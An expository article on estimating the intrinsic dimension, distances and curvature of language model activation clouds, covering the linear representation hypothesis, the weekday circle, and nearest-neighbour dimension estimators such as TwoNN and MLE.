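# Measuring the Intrinsic Geometry of Neural Network Activation Spaces

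## Activations as points, and what their geometry means

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of D numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in D-dimensional space, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. This space is called the activation space, and D is its ambient dimension. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 32 layers, D is 4,096. Many inputs produce a cloud of points. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, study the shape of this cloud. They estimate how many dimensions it occupies, how far apart its points are along paths that stay inside it, and how strongly it bends. They use these estimates to draw conclusions about how the network represents dates, colours, places or character traits.

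### Fixing the object

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for each token at every layer. The phrase "the model's activations" therefore refers to a specific cloud of points only after we choose a set of inputs, a layer, and a token position.

Work on the days of the week shows how much these choices affect the results. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes three days after Friday, and looked for a circular arrangement of the days in its activations. They recovered a circle across the layers at the token that names the starting day. At the final token, where the model computes its answer, they could not reliably recover a circle of answers before layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. In *Spokes, not a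 Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the same model on excerpts of web text. A simple classifier could identify the day almost perfectly at the weekday token, but at later tokens its accuracy fell close to chance in most layers, and the ring shrank to about a tenth of its radius at the weekday token.

The geometry depends as much on the inputs as on the position. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences stating both a clock time and a day, the activations varied most along a direction that tracked the hour, and the days appeared only in the second and third directions. In web text, activations for a single weekday scattered over 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of that scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days in the same direction by the same amount. Subtracting this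 shift reduced the scatter to 0.23.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. In one of their examples, linear classifiers were trained on the activations of a network that had learned the board game Othello. They were only 62 to 75% accurate at classifying a piece as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying it as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Claims about dimension, distance and curvature need to be equally specific, because each is a property of one particular cloud of activations.

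### Manifolds, distances and two kinds of curvature

A manifold is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space close up, though it may bend overall. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold, since it looks flat to someone standing on it and two coordinates, latitude and longitude, locate a point. The number d is called the intrinsic dimension, and it can be far smaller than D, the dimension of the surrounding space. For example, a curve that winds through 4,096-dimensional space still has an intrinsic dimension of one.

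The tangent space at a point on a d-dimensional manifold is the flat d-dimensional space that best fits the manifold near that point. For a curve it is the tangent line, and for a globe it is the plane that touches the globe at that point. If a function f maps d coordinates u to points on the manifold in activation space, the partial derivatives of f at u form the columns of a matrix J, and these columns span the tangent space at f(u).

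A metric is a rule that gives the length of a small step at each point. The usual metric uses the step's straight-line length in the surrounding space, so a small change du in the coordinates has squared length duᵀJᵀJ du. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold. With this metric, the geodesic distance is always at least the straight-line distance.

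A manifold's extrinsic curvature is how it bends within the surrounding space, which makes its tangent space tilt from point to point. Its intrinsic curvature is the curvature that can be detected by measuring distances within the manifold alone.

The angle alone locates a point on a circle of radius 1, so d is 1, and the circle lies in a plane, so D is 2. Two opposite points are π ≈ 3.14 apart along the circle and 2 apart in a straight line, a ratio of 1.57. For nearby points, the two distances are almost equal. The circle bends in the plane but has no intrinsic curvature. The same is true of every curve, because it can be straightened like a piece of string without changing any lengths along it.

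The same is true of a sheet of paper, which has one more dimension. Suppose a sheet of width π is rolled into half a tube of radius 1, so that the point (u, v) on the paper moves to (cos u, sin u, v) in space. A small step then has squared length sin²u du² + cos²u du² + dv², which equals du² + dv², the formula for a flat sheet. Rolling therefore doesn't change distances along the paper, so the angles of a triangle drawn on it still sum to 180 degrees. But the two long edges are now 2 apart in a straight line through space, while they are still π apart along the paper. If the sheet is rolled more tightly into a spiral, points on neighbouring turns can almost touch even though the path between them along the paper is long.

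A sphere cannot be flattened in this way. On a globe of radius 1, a path from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles. These total 270 degrees, compared with 180 for a flat triangle. The equator is also shorter than a flat circle of the same radius. Every point on it lies 1.57 from the pole along the surface, and a flat circle of that radius would measure 9.87 around, but the equator measures 6.28. Both differences can be measured without leaving the surface, so this curvature is intrinsic, though the sphere also has extrinsic curvature.

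Opposite points on the sphere are again 3.14 apart along the surface and 2 apart through the interior. The ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance is 1.57 on the circle, the half-tube and the sphere, so a ratio above 1 indicates bending but does not distinguish a rolled sheet from a ball.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Many methods for reading or editing a model's internal state assume that the model represents concepts linearly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if "features correspond to directions in activation space". A feature here is a property of the input, such as the text being in French. Each feature i has a fixed vector Wᵢ, and when features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation contains the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The strengths can be nonlinear functions of the input, but the map from strengths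 to activation must be linear. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks encode their features in this way.

The claim can be made about all features (the strong form) or only some (the weak form). A single counterexample refutes the strong form. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the claim was never meant to cover the feature that failed.

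The word "direction" is also ambiguous. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two parts of the linear representation hypothesis: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that a model's state is a sum of a few such representations. They dispute only the first. Chris Olah, replying in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that the original definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale linearly. He considers adding and scaling the deeper property. A feature with this property can have several dimensions, but scaling it may change only its intensity, so its meaning can change only with the angle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also count a circular feature in a two-dimensional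 plane as compatible with linearity.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) states the one-dimensional version of the hypothesis as three testable claims. The vector from "man" to "woman" should be parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen". A linear function of the activation should recover the concept, in this case gender. Adding the right vector should change that concept while leaving unrelated ones alone.

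The hypothesis concerns where concepts sit in the surrounding space, not distances within a manifold, so a manifold with no intrinsic curvature can still conflict with it. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, their positions along the line through the centre and Monday are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A line at another angle could give seven different positions, but no line can keep every day next to both its neighbours, because the first and last days along it each have only one day beside them. The week therefore needs two directions, even though the circle is intrinsically flat.

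The cloud of activations can also be curved when every feature is one-dimensional. For example, if three features have perpendicular directions and their strengths x, y and z always satisfy x² + y² + z² = 1, the one-dimensional hypothesis holds exactly, but the cloud is a sphere. Similar constraints are common because many networks rescale each activation vector to a standard length before passing it on.

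A language model's output probabilities depend on inner products between a vector for the context and a vector for each candidate word. Park and colleagues show that transforming all the word vectors by any invertible matrix, and applying the compensating transformation to the context vectors, leaves every probability unchanged. Training therefore does not determine which lengths and angles are correct. Suppose such a transformation stretches the unit circle to twice its width along one axis. The ratio of distance along the curve to straight-line distance, which was 1.57 for opposite points on the circle, becomes 1.21 for the points at the ends of the long axis and 2.42 for those at the ends of the short one. Straight lines stay straight, and the curve's intrinsic dimension stays at 1. The proof covers only the last layer, but Yao and colleagues observe more generally that much of the evidence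 researchers bring to the hypothesis relies on a notion of length or angle, even though the hypothesis itself does not need one.

### The weekday circle

In the best-known real example, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, then examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. For one group from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Other groups had circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century, also in order. The circle of days appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variation, and intensity varied along the first, so the shape resembles a cone, as one would expect from Olah's rays. Mistral 7B and Llama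 3 8B, two larger models, also have circles of days and months.

To show that such a plane is more than two ordinary features, Engels and colleagues called a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Real data meet this definition only to some degree. The weekday group ranked ninth among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a score based on the two conditions. They accept that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but they object that no single line contains it.

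Finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show how the model uses it. GPT-2 has one but solved only 8 of 49 problems of the form "two days from Monday". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing the circular part of an early activation changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the circle in those models encodes the starting day. Yet Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does not reach its answer by rotating the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays.

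It is also unclear whether the days of the week form a continuous circle or only seven points on one. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times. The shifts went in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Sentences expressing doubt between two days did not produce activations in the gap between them either. The activations moved towards the centre along the radius of one candidate day, ending 21 to 27% closer to the centre when the doubt was greatest.

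Olah gave continuity as a reason to speak of one multidimensional feature, using the example that midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. By that standard, the newer evidence favours seven separate directions in a shared plane, each with its own intensity. The one-dimensional hypothesis allows this but does not explain why the directions follow calendar order. The plane can still count as a single irreducible feature under the statistical definition of Engels and colleagues, which does not require continuity. The weekday circle is therefore weaker evidence against the strict one-dimensional hypothesis than its shape suggests. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a continuous one, such as colour, would behave differently.

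### What the measurements could change

If a cloud of activations forms a continuous circle, one variable is enough to describe it, but counting the flat directions it spans gives two. Intrinsic dimension can therefore help estimate how many variables a layer carries.

The choice of distance measure affects which concepts count as close. On a circle, straight-line and geodesic distance rank all pairs in the same order, though the relative sizes of the distances differ. On a tightly rolled sheet, the two measures can give different neighbours, so a search for similar concepts by straight-line distance could return points that are on a nearby turn of the roll but far away along the sheet.

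Steering changes a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour, usually by adding one fixed vector. This straight-line edit may be inappropriate when the activations lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) reports smoother changes in output when steering follows the weekday curve instead. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model that predicts images of a car in a valley and encodes the car's position along a curve. Straight-line edits between two positions pass through regions where the predicted image is garbled. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) treats ratios of geodesic to straight-line distance well above 1 as grounds for rejecting the linear hypothesis in language models. That inference holds only if the ratio is measured accurately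 and the curvature reflects the concept in question rather than some other variation in the cloud.

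## Whether a sample of activations can reveal a manifold

An estimator of dimension, distance or curvature returns a number for any cloud of points, even one that lies on no manifold. Most estimators assume that the points lie on one smooth manifold, that its intrinsic dimension is the same everywhere, that the sample is dense enough for each point's nearest neighbours to be close to it on the manifold, and that noise moves the points only slightly off the manifold. Papers often leave these assumptions unstated, but Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, states the first two. Mabrok hypothesizes that, at each layer, every activation a language model can produce from any text lies on a single smooth, connected manifold with far fewer than D dimensions.

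### One smooth manifold of constant dimension

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this idea on token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. Their null hypothesis is that the neighbourhood of a token is a smooth manifold that doesn't bend too sharply. They define the limit on bending using the manifold's reach, the largest distance from the manifold within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on it. The reach is small if the manifold bends tightly or folds so that two sheets come close together.

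The test counts the tokens within a radius r of the chosen token. On a d-dimensional manifold this count grows in proportion to r^d, so doubling a small radius takes in 4 times as many points on a surface and 8 times as many in a solid. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly at a radius below the reach, the test rejects the null hypothesis. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, which they call a fibre bundle, that allows the manifold some thickness. A long narrow strip, for example, looks two-dimensional at radii below its width and one-dimensional at larger radii. Under this hypothesis the slope may fall but not rise as r grows.

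They applied both tests to every token of four open-weight models, at a significance level of 0.001. The last two columns of the table give the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the slopes.

| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle | Slope, smaller radii | Slope, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 20 / 389 / 531 | 8 / 14 / 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 / 4,096 / 4,096 | 8 / 11 / 14 |
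| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 9 / 48 / 220 | 5 / 6 / 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 2 / 108 / 235 | 2 / 5 / 145 |

The manifold rejections make up 0.10 to 0.14% of each vocabulary. An uncorrected test at this significance level would reject about 0.1% of tokens by chance even if the null hypothesis were true everywhere, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on the correction for multiple testing, which Robinson and colleagues say their p-values include. The smallest p-values are safer evidence than the counts. GPT-2's is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and multiplying it by the number of tokens, a severe correction, still gives only 0.0015. The same correction leaves the smallest p-value in each of the other models at about 0.01 or less. One irregular token is enough to refute the claim that the whole set is a smooth manifold with the assumed reach. The test is uninformative about the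 other 99.9% of tokens, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it.

A rejection may mean that the neighbourhood contains a true singularity, such as a sharp point, or only that it bends more tightly than the assumed reach allows. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and acknowledge that it is hard to estimate accurately.

The spread of slopes bears on the second premise, that the dimension is constant. In GPT-2, a quarter of tokens have a small-radius slope of 20 or less, and another quarter have one of 531 or more. Some slopes are too large to be literal dimensions. At a slope of 4,096, as in Llemma 7B, the count would rise from one token to all 32,016 while the radius grew by only 0.25%. Such a slope mainly shows that many tokens lie at almost the same distance, which is common in high dimensions and has little to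 do with manifolds. The large-radius slopes are more plausible as dimensions, and they also vary.

Local dimension also varied in other studies. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) describes the embedding space of language models as a collection of pieces with different dimensions. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) found that the local dimension of a game-playing agent's internal states was higher near goals and where its choice of action seemed uncertain. Averaging the dimension over all states would have hidden both patterns.

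Mabrok replies that Robinson and colleagues tested only the input vectors, and that later layers may organise activations into a manifold. In six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Mabrok estimated intrinsic dimensions of 1 to 3% of D and found curvature consistent with a smooth manifold. But these estimates assume a manifold, so they are weak evidence for one. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the irregularities persist through a typical language model to its output. The conditions can hold only if the token set fits inside a manifold with fewer than D/2 dimensions. Judging by the median small-radius slopes, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B meet the conditions and the other two models don't. Robinson and colleagues leave experiments on the outputs to future work, so the question remains open for later layers.

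### Several manifolds instead of one

A cloud can violate both premises and still have a simple structure. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that image data lie on several separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. A handwritten 8, for instance, can vary in more ways than a handwritten 1.

Brown and colleagues tested for separation using image generators that pass random vectors through a continuous function. Such a function maps a connected set to another connected set, so if the manifolds are separate, a single generator has to produce some images that fall in the gaps between them. Separate generators for each class, trained with the same total computation, should do better. On handwritten digits, they scored 13.5 on a measure of mismatch with real images, compared with 19.1 for a single generator and 23.7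 for separate generators trained on random groups. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the separate generators did worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class.

They then estimated the dimension of each class. The estimates varied widely between classes in five of the six datasets, all except the photographs of house numbers. In the datasets they checked by subsampling, the estimates varied much more between classes than between random subsamples of one class, again except for the house numbers.

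A single dimension estimate for a union of manifolds may not match the dimension of any of them. Brown and colleagues generated 64,000 images of golden retrievers by varying 120 input numbers, and another 64,000 by varying only one. The estimated dimensions were 22 and 3, and the estimate for the combined set was 5. Their estimator in effect averages the reciprocals of the dimensions, which pulls the result toward the lower one. These results are for images, but an estimator that pools activations from unrelated texts has the same problem.

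### A manifold for a single concept

Even if the whole activation space is not one manifold, the activations for a single concept might be. In response to Robinson and colleagues, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that a smooth manifold approximates the data within each sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meanings, and calls this "deliberately weaker" than a global claim. The weekday curve of Wurgaft and colleagues supports the idea that a single concept's activations can form a manifold. Distances along the curve approximately matched distances between the model's output distributions, and did so better than straight-line distances.

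However, a smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points, so fitting one doesn't show that the stretches between the points represent anything in the model. Gupta and colleagues looked for texts whose activations fall in those stretches, and also tested how Llama-3.1-8B responds to activations there. They moved the weekday activation around the fitted curve in equal steps at layer 2 and recorded the effect on later layers and on the output. The response changed much more between days than near each day, so it looked like a staircase with seven steps. The same movement at layer 28 produced a smoother response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found, but so little computation remains after that layer that a gradual change passes almost directly into the output.

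In a further test, Gupta and colleagues asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance off the curve, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The staircase is less decisive than this result because the model's scores for the weekday names account for much of it. They also caution that a weak response may not reliably mark where real activations lie.

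Restricting the manifold claim to a single concept also leaves fewer data points to support it, which puts more weight on the third premise.

### How dense a sample must be

If n points fill a unit cube of d dimensions evenly, each has a cell of volume 1/n, with sides of length n^(−1/d). For 10,000 points, the spacing is therefore 0.01 in 2 dimensions, 0.40 in 10 and 0.63 in 20. In 20 dimensions, adjacent points are more than half the cube's width apart, so a "local" neighbourhood covers much of the manifold. Halving the spacing takes 2^d times as many points, which is 4 times as many in 2 dimensions, 1,024 times in 10 and about a million times in 20. A spacing of 0.01 in 20 dimensions would take 10⁴⁰ points.

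The d in this calculation is the intrinsic dimension. A sample of 10,000 points covers a flat two-dimensional sheet equally well whether the sheet lies in a 3-dimensional space or a 4,096-dimensional one. But we need to know d to judge whether the sample is large enough, and d is often what we want to estimate.

Estimating curvature requires especially dense samples, because curvature depends on how the manifold departs from its tangent space over short distances. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, acknowledge that common image datasets are too sparse for this. They therefore made 1,024 artificial neighbours for each image by removing combinations of its ten faintest components, and passed them through the network. This samples the area around each image densely, but only in the directions that the procedure creates. They therefore measured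 the curvature of the network's response to slight changes in detail, which may differ from the curvature of the set of natural images.

### Distance concentration

In high dimensions, the distances between points can also become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the coordinates vary independently, the average of this sum grows in proportion to D, but its spread grows only in proportion to √D. Relative to their average, distances therefore vary less as D grows, until a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away.

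For example, if each coordinate follows a normal distribution with variance 1, the typical distance between two points in D dimensions is about √(2D), with a standard deviation close to 1 whenever D is large. At D = 300 the typical distance is 24.5. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) simulated 10,000 such distances in *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, and none was below 20. Distances already cluster around their average at 50 dimensions. In *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008), 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional unit cube had a median nearest-neighbour distance of 1.97 and an average pairwise distance of 2.87. In a unit square, the nearest of 10,000 random points is typically about a hundred times closer than the average one.

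When distances are this similar, a slight disturbance can change which point is nearest. Some points also become hubs, which appear among the nearest neighbours of many others without resembling them.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds the same pattern of concentration in Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and treats it as a general property of high-dimensional geometry. But a large D isn't enough to produce it. If the points lie on a two-dimensional sheet, their distances vary as they would on any such sheet, whatever D is. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many real datasets have low intrinsic dimension, which greatly weakens concentration.

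Measurements on language models are mixed. Nielsen and colleagues ran five models on 50,000 short excerpts from each of three text collections and took the last-layer activation at each excerpt's final token. In every model there was a gap between zero and the smallest distances, though the distances were less tightly bunched than in the simulation. There were also hubs, which were neighbours of excerpts with unrelated meanings. Among the vectors that represent vocabulary items at the model's output, distances concentrated in Pythia and OPT but not in OLMo, Mistral or Llama. All five models also had hubs among these vectors, mostly junk tokens such as long runs of spaces. Neighbours may therefore be meaningless even when distances don't concentrate, so any method that starts from a list of nearest neighbours needs to check for hubs.

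### Noise

Suppose each coordinate of every point has independent noise with standard deviation s. The difference between two points then has noise with variance 2s² in each coordinate, which adds about 2Ds² to their squared distance over D coordinates. Two points originally a distance r apart therefore end up about √(r² + 2Ds²) apart, which is about s√(2D) if they originally coincided.

Noise that is tiny in each coordinate can therefore dominate the distances. For example, the seven days of the week might be evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 in a 4,096-dimensional activation space, with noise of standard deviation s = 0.01 in each coordinate. Two activations for Monday would then be about 0.91 apart, which is more than the 0.87 between the noise-free positions of Monday and Tuesday. Below this scale the cloud spreads in all 4,096 directions, so an estimator that uses only very close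 neighbours measures the dimension of the noise.

Noise can leave the order of the neighbours intact, because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) shows that, as D grows, the order becomes almost certainly correct if the gap between the true squared distances grows faster than √D. If the gap grows more slowly, the chance that the order is correct approaches 50%. Neighbours can therefore be correct even when distances concentrate. In the weekday example with Gaussian noise, the paper's formula makes it practically certain that Monday's activation is closer to Tuesday's than to Wednesday's. But if one point truly coincides with Monday and another is 0.05 away, the first appears closer only about 54% of the time. The noise preserves the coarse arrangement but obscures the fine structure, which is a problem for estimators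 that rely on the closest neighbours.

Reducing the number of dimensions first may not help. In experiments by Vandaele and colleagues, common dimension-reduction methods began to recover the true structure at the same threshold where the order of neighbours became reliable.

The assumption of independent noise also fits language models poorly. Apart from rounding, a model produces the same activations every time it processes the same text. When we study weekdays, everything else in the text acts as noise, and it tends to shift many coordinates together. This variation adds dimensions to the cloud, and an estimator counts them along with the concept's own. Subtracting the shift that all seven weekdays share, as Gupta and colleagues did, removes some of this variation but requires versions of each text that differ only in the concept.

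### Checks for an estimate

These premises can fail to different degrees, so an estimate is only as credible as the evidence that its method works on similar point clouds. The most direct evidence comes from testing the method on synthetic manifolds whose geometry is known. These should match the real data in number of points, ambient dimension and noise, and should have the intrinsic dimension that the researcher claims to have found. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) ran two popular dimension estimators on manifolds of known dimension. The estimates fell further below the truth as the true dimension rose, so accuracy in low dimensions doesn't carry over to high ones. Kaufman and Azencot validated their curvature method on two-dimensional spheres and ellipsoids, so its accuracy in higher dimensions is unknown.

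A second comparison uses a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It matches their spread in every direction but contains no curve or curved surface. If a method gives the cloud the same dimension, curvature or distance ratio as the activations, the covariance is enough to explain the result, so it is not evidence of a curved manifold.

Researchers can also repeat the estimate on random subsamples, as Brown and colleagues did. If it keeps rising or falling as the sample grows, it has not converged. But a stable estimate can still be biased in high dimensions, because adding points there barely reduces the spacing between them. Doubling the sample reduces the spacing by 29% in 2 dimensions but by only 3.4% in 20.

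Retraining the network from a different random start shows whether a result depends on the task or on one set of weights. Kaufman and Azencot trained ten copies of one network, and also measured untrained networks to see which patterns appear without learning. Retraining a large language model is rarely affordable, but comparing existing models can serve a similar purpose. Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B have identical vocabularies, yet Robinson and colleagues found largely different irregular tokens in the two, so those irregularities depend on training, not just the language.

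Finally, methods that work in different ways should agree. Schulte and Rügamer point out that three widely used dimension estimators, TwoNN, MLE and Gride, rely on ratios of nearest-neighbour distances and target the same quantity. They are likely to fail together when neighbours are far away or noisy, so their agreement adds little evidence. Agreement between a neighbour-based estimate and one from a learned decoder is more informative. So is an intervention showing that moving activations along the manifold changes the model's output in the way expected from the manifold's geometry.

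## Intrinsic dimension and its estimators

Most estimators of intrinsic dimension rely on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the search radius, because the definition gives no way to compute the dimension from a list of activations.

### Pointwise dimension

Let μ(B(x, r)) be the share of a cloud's probability that lies within distance r of a point x. If the cloud fills a d-dimensional manifold smoothly, this share is roughly c·r^d for small r, where the constant c depends on how dense the cloud is near x. The pointwise dimension at x is the exponent d, or formally the limit of

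log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

as r shrinks to zero.

For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the share within a small distance r of any point is about r/π, so the pointwise dimension is 1. The formula approaches this limit slowly because of the constant 1/π, and still gives 1.25 at r = 0.01. Comparing two radii removes the constant. Doubling r from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the share, so the estimated dimension is log 2 / log 2 = 1. Nearest-neighbour estimators use ratios of distances for the same reason.

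We cannot compute this limit from a finite sample. As Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, a curve can pass through any finite set of points, so intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution that produced a dataset, not of the dataset itself. Schulte and Rügamer prove that, for language models, even the distribution of activations has a pointwise dimension of exactly zero. There are only countably many texts, so every text that can occur has some positive probability. As r shrinks, the share of the distribution within r of that text's activation never falls below this probability, while log r goes to minus infinity, so the ratio of the log share to log r goes to zero. A nonzero estimate for a language model therefore describes how fast neighbours accumulate over some range of distances, and it means little unless we know the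 range.

### Linear dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most and the variance λᵢ along each. One measure of linear dimension is the number of directions needed to account for, say, 95% of the total variance. Another is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which equals n when the variance is spread equally over n directions.

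The circle has variance ½ along each of two directions, so its participation ratio is 2, although its intrinsic dimension is 1. The gap is larger for the closed curve with coordinates cos u, sin u, cos 2u, sin 2u and so on up to cos 10u, sin 10u. This curve has equal variance in 20 directions, so its participation ratio is 20, but its intrinsic dimension is still 1 because the single number u locates every point on it. The participation ratio can also be smaller than the intrinsic dimension. A solid ten-dimensional box with one side ten times as long as the others has an intrinsic dimension of 10 but a participation ratio of only 1.2, because almost all its variance lies along the long side.

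Linear and intrinsic dimension can rank the same clouds in opposite orders. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that works through a sequence of hidden vectors before it writes an answer. On school mathematics and programming problems, the sequences that led to correct answers had a lower effective rank, which is a linear measure, but a higher intrinsic dimension, so the choice of measure determines whether successful reasoning looks simpler or more complex.

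Local PCA is a compromise between the two approaches. It applies PCA to each point's nearest neighbours, where the manifold is nearly flat, and counts the directions with large variance. It is hard to decide which variances count as large. Binnie and colleagues tried eight rules on 5,000 points from a curved six-dimensional manifold in 36-dimensional space, and the estimates ranged from 5.3 to 11.1. Local PCA also can't return a dimension higher than the number of neighbours it uses, so it needs large neighbourhoods in high dimensions, where they are least likely to be flat.

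### TwoNN

The TwoNN estimator, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and second-nearest neighbour, r₂. It assumes that the manifold is flat and the density is uniform within distance r₂ of each point.

1. Draw a d-dimensional ball of radius r₂ around the point. The only other point inside it is the nearest neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball because the density is even.
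2. For any t above 1, a smaller ball of radius r₂/t has t^(−d) times the volume. The nearest neighbour lies inside this smaller ball with probability t^(−d). This is the same event as the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeding t.
3. It follows that ln(r₂/r₁) exceeds s with probability e^(−ds). This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is 1/d.
4. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) over N points therefore estimates 1/d, which gives d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

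Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.60. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182, 0.300 and 0.470, which sum to 1.097, so the estimate is 5 / 1.097, or about 4.6. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √N, so with five points it is about 2. Many implementations instead sort the ratios, discard the largest ones because they are noisy, and fit a straight line whose slope is d.

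This derivation does not use the ambient dimension D. Schulte and Rügamer tested the effect of D by placing point clouds of true dimension 50 in spaces of different dimensions, and the estimates barely changed.

A high intrinsic dimension makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 at d = 2, 1.07 at d = 10 and 1.007 at d = 100. At d = 100, the second neighbour is typically less than 1% farther away than the first, and the estimate depends entirely on that difference. If uneven density or the edge of the manifold raises the average logarithm of the ratios by 0.005, then at d = 2 the average rises from 0.500 to 0.505 and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.98. At d = 100, the average rises from 0.010 to 0.015 and the estimate falls from 100 to 67.

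Random error, by contrast, stays near 1/√N of the estimate in any dimension, which is 1% for 10,000 points. A TwoNN result can therefore have a narrow error bar and still be far from the true dimension.

### Using more neighbours

The maximum-likelihood estimator that Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004 applies the same reasoning to k neighbours. If T_j is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the other k − 1 neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of radius T_k, and each ln(T_k/T_j) again has mean 1/d. The estimate at x is

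d(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ ln(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. With k = 2 the sum has a single term, the logarithm that TwoNN uses.

To combine the estimates from all the points, Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average. This is too high for small k, because a few points whose neighbors lie at unusually similar distances produce very large values. Under the estimator's assumptions, the average is too high by a factor of (k−1)/(k−2), which doubles the result at k = 3 and adds 6% at k = 20. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result, as TwoNN does. In tests by Binnie and colleagues on two six-dimensional manifolds, this greatly improved the estimates for small k.

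Gride, a third estimator in the same family, compares a point's distances to neighbours of two chosen ranks, such as the second and fourth or the 32nd and 64th. Doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the radius that encloses them by about 2^(1/d), so d is roughly ln 2 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances. Gride refines this estimate by choosing the d that makes all the observed ratios most likely. It is designed to skip the closest neighbours, whose distances may be mostly noise.

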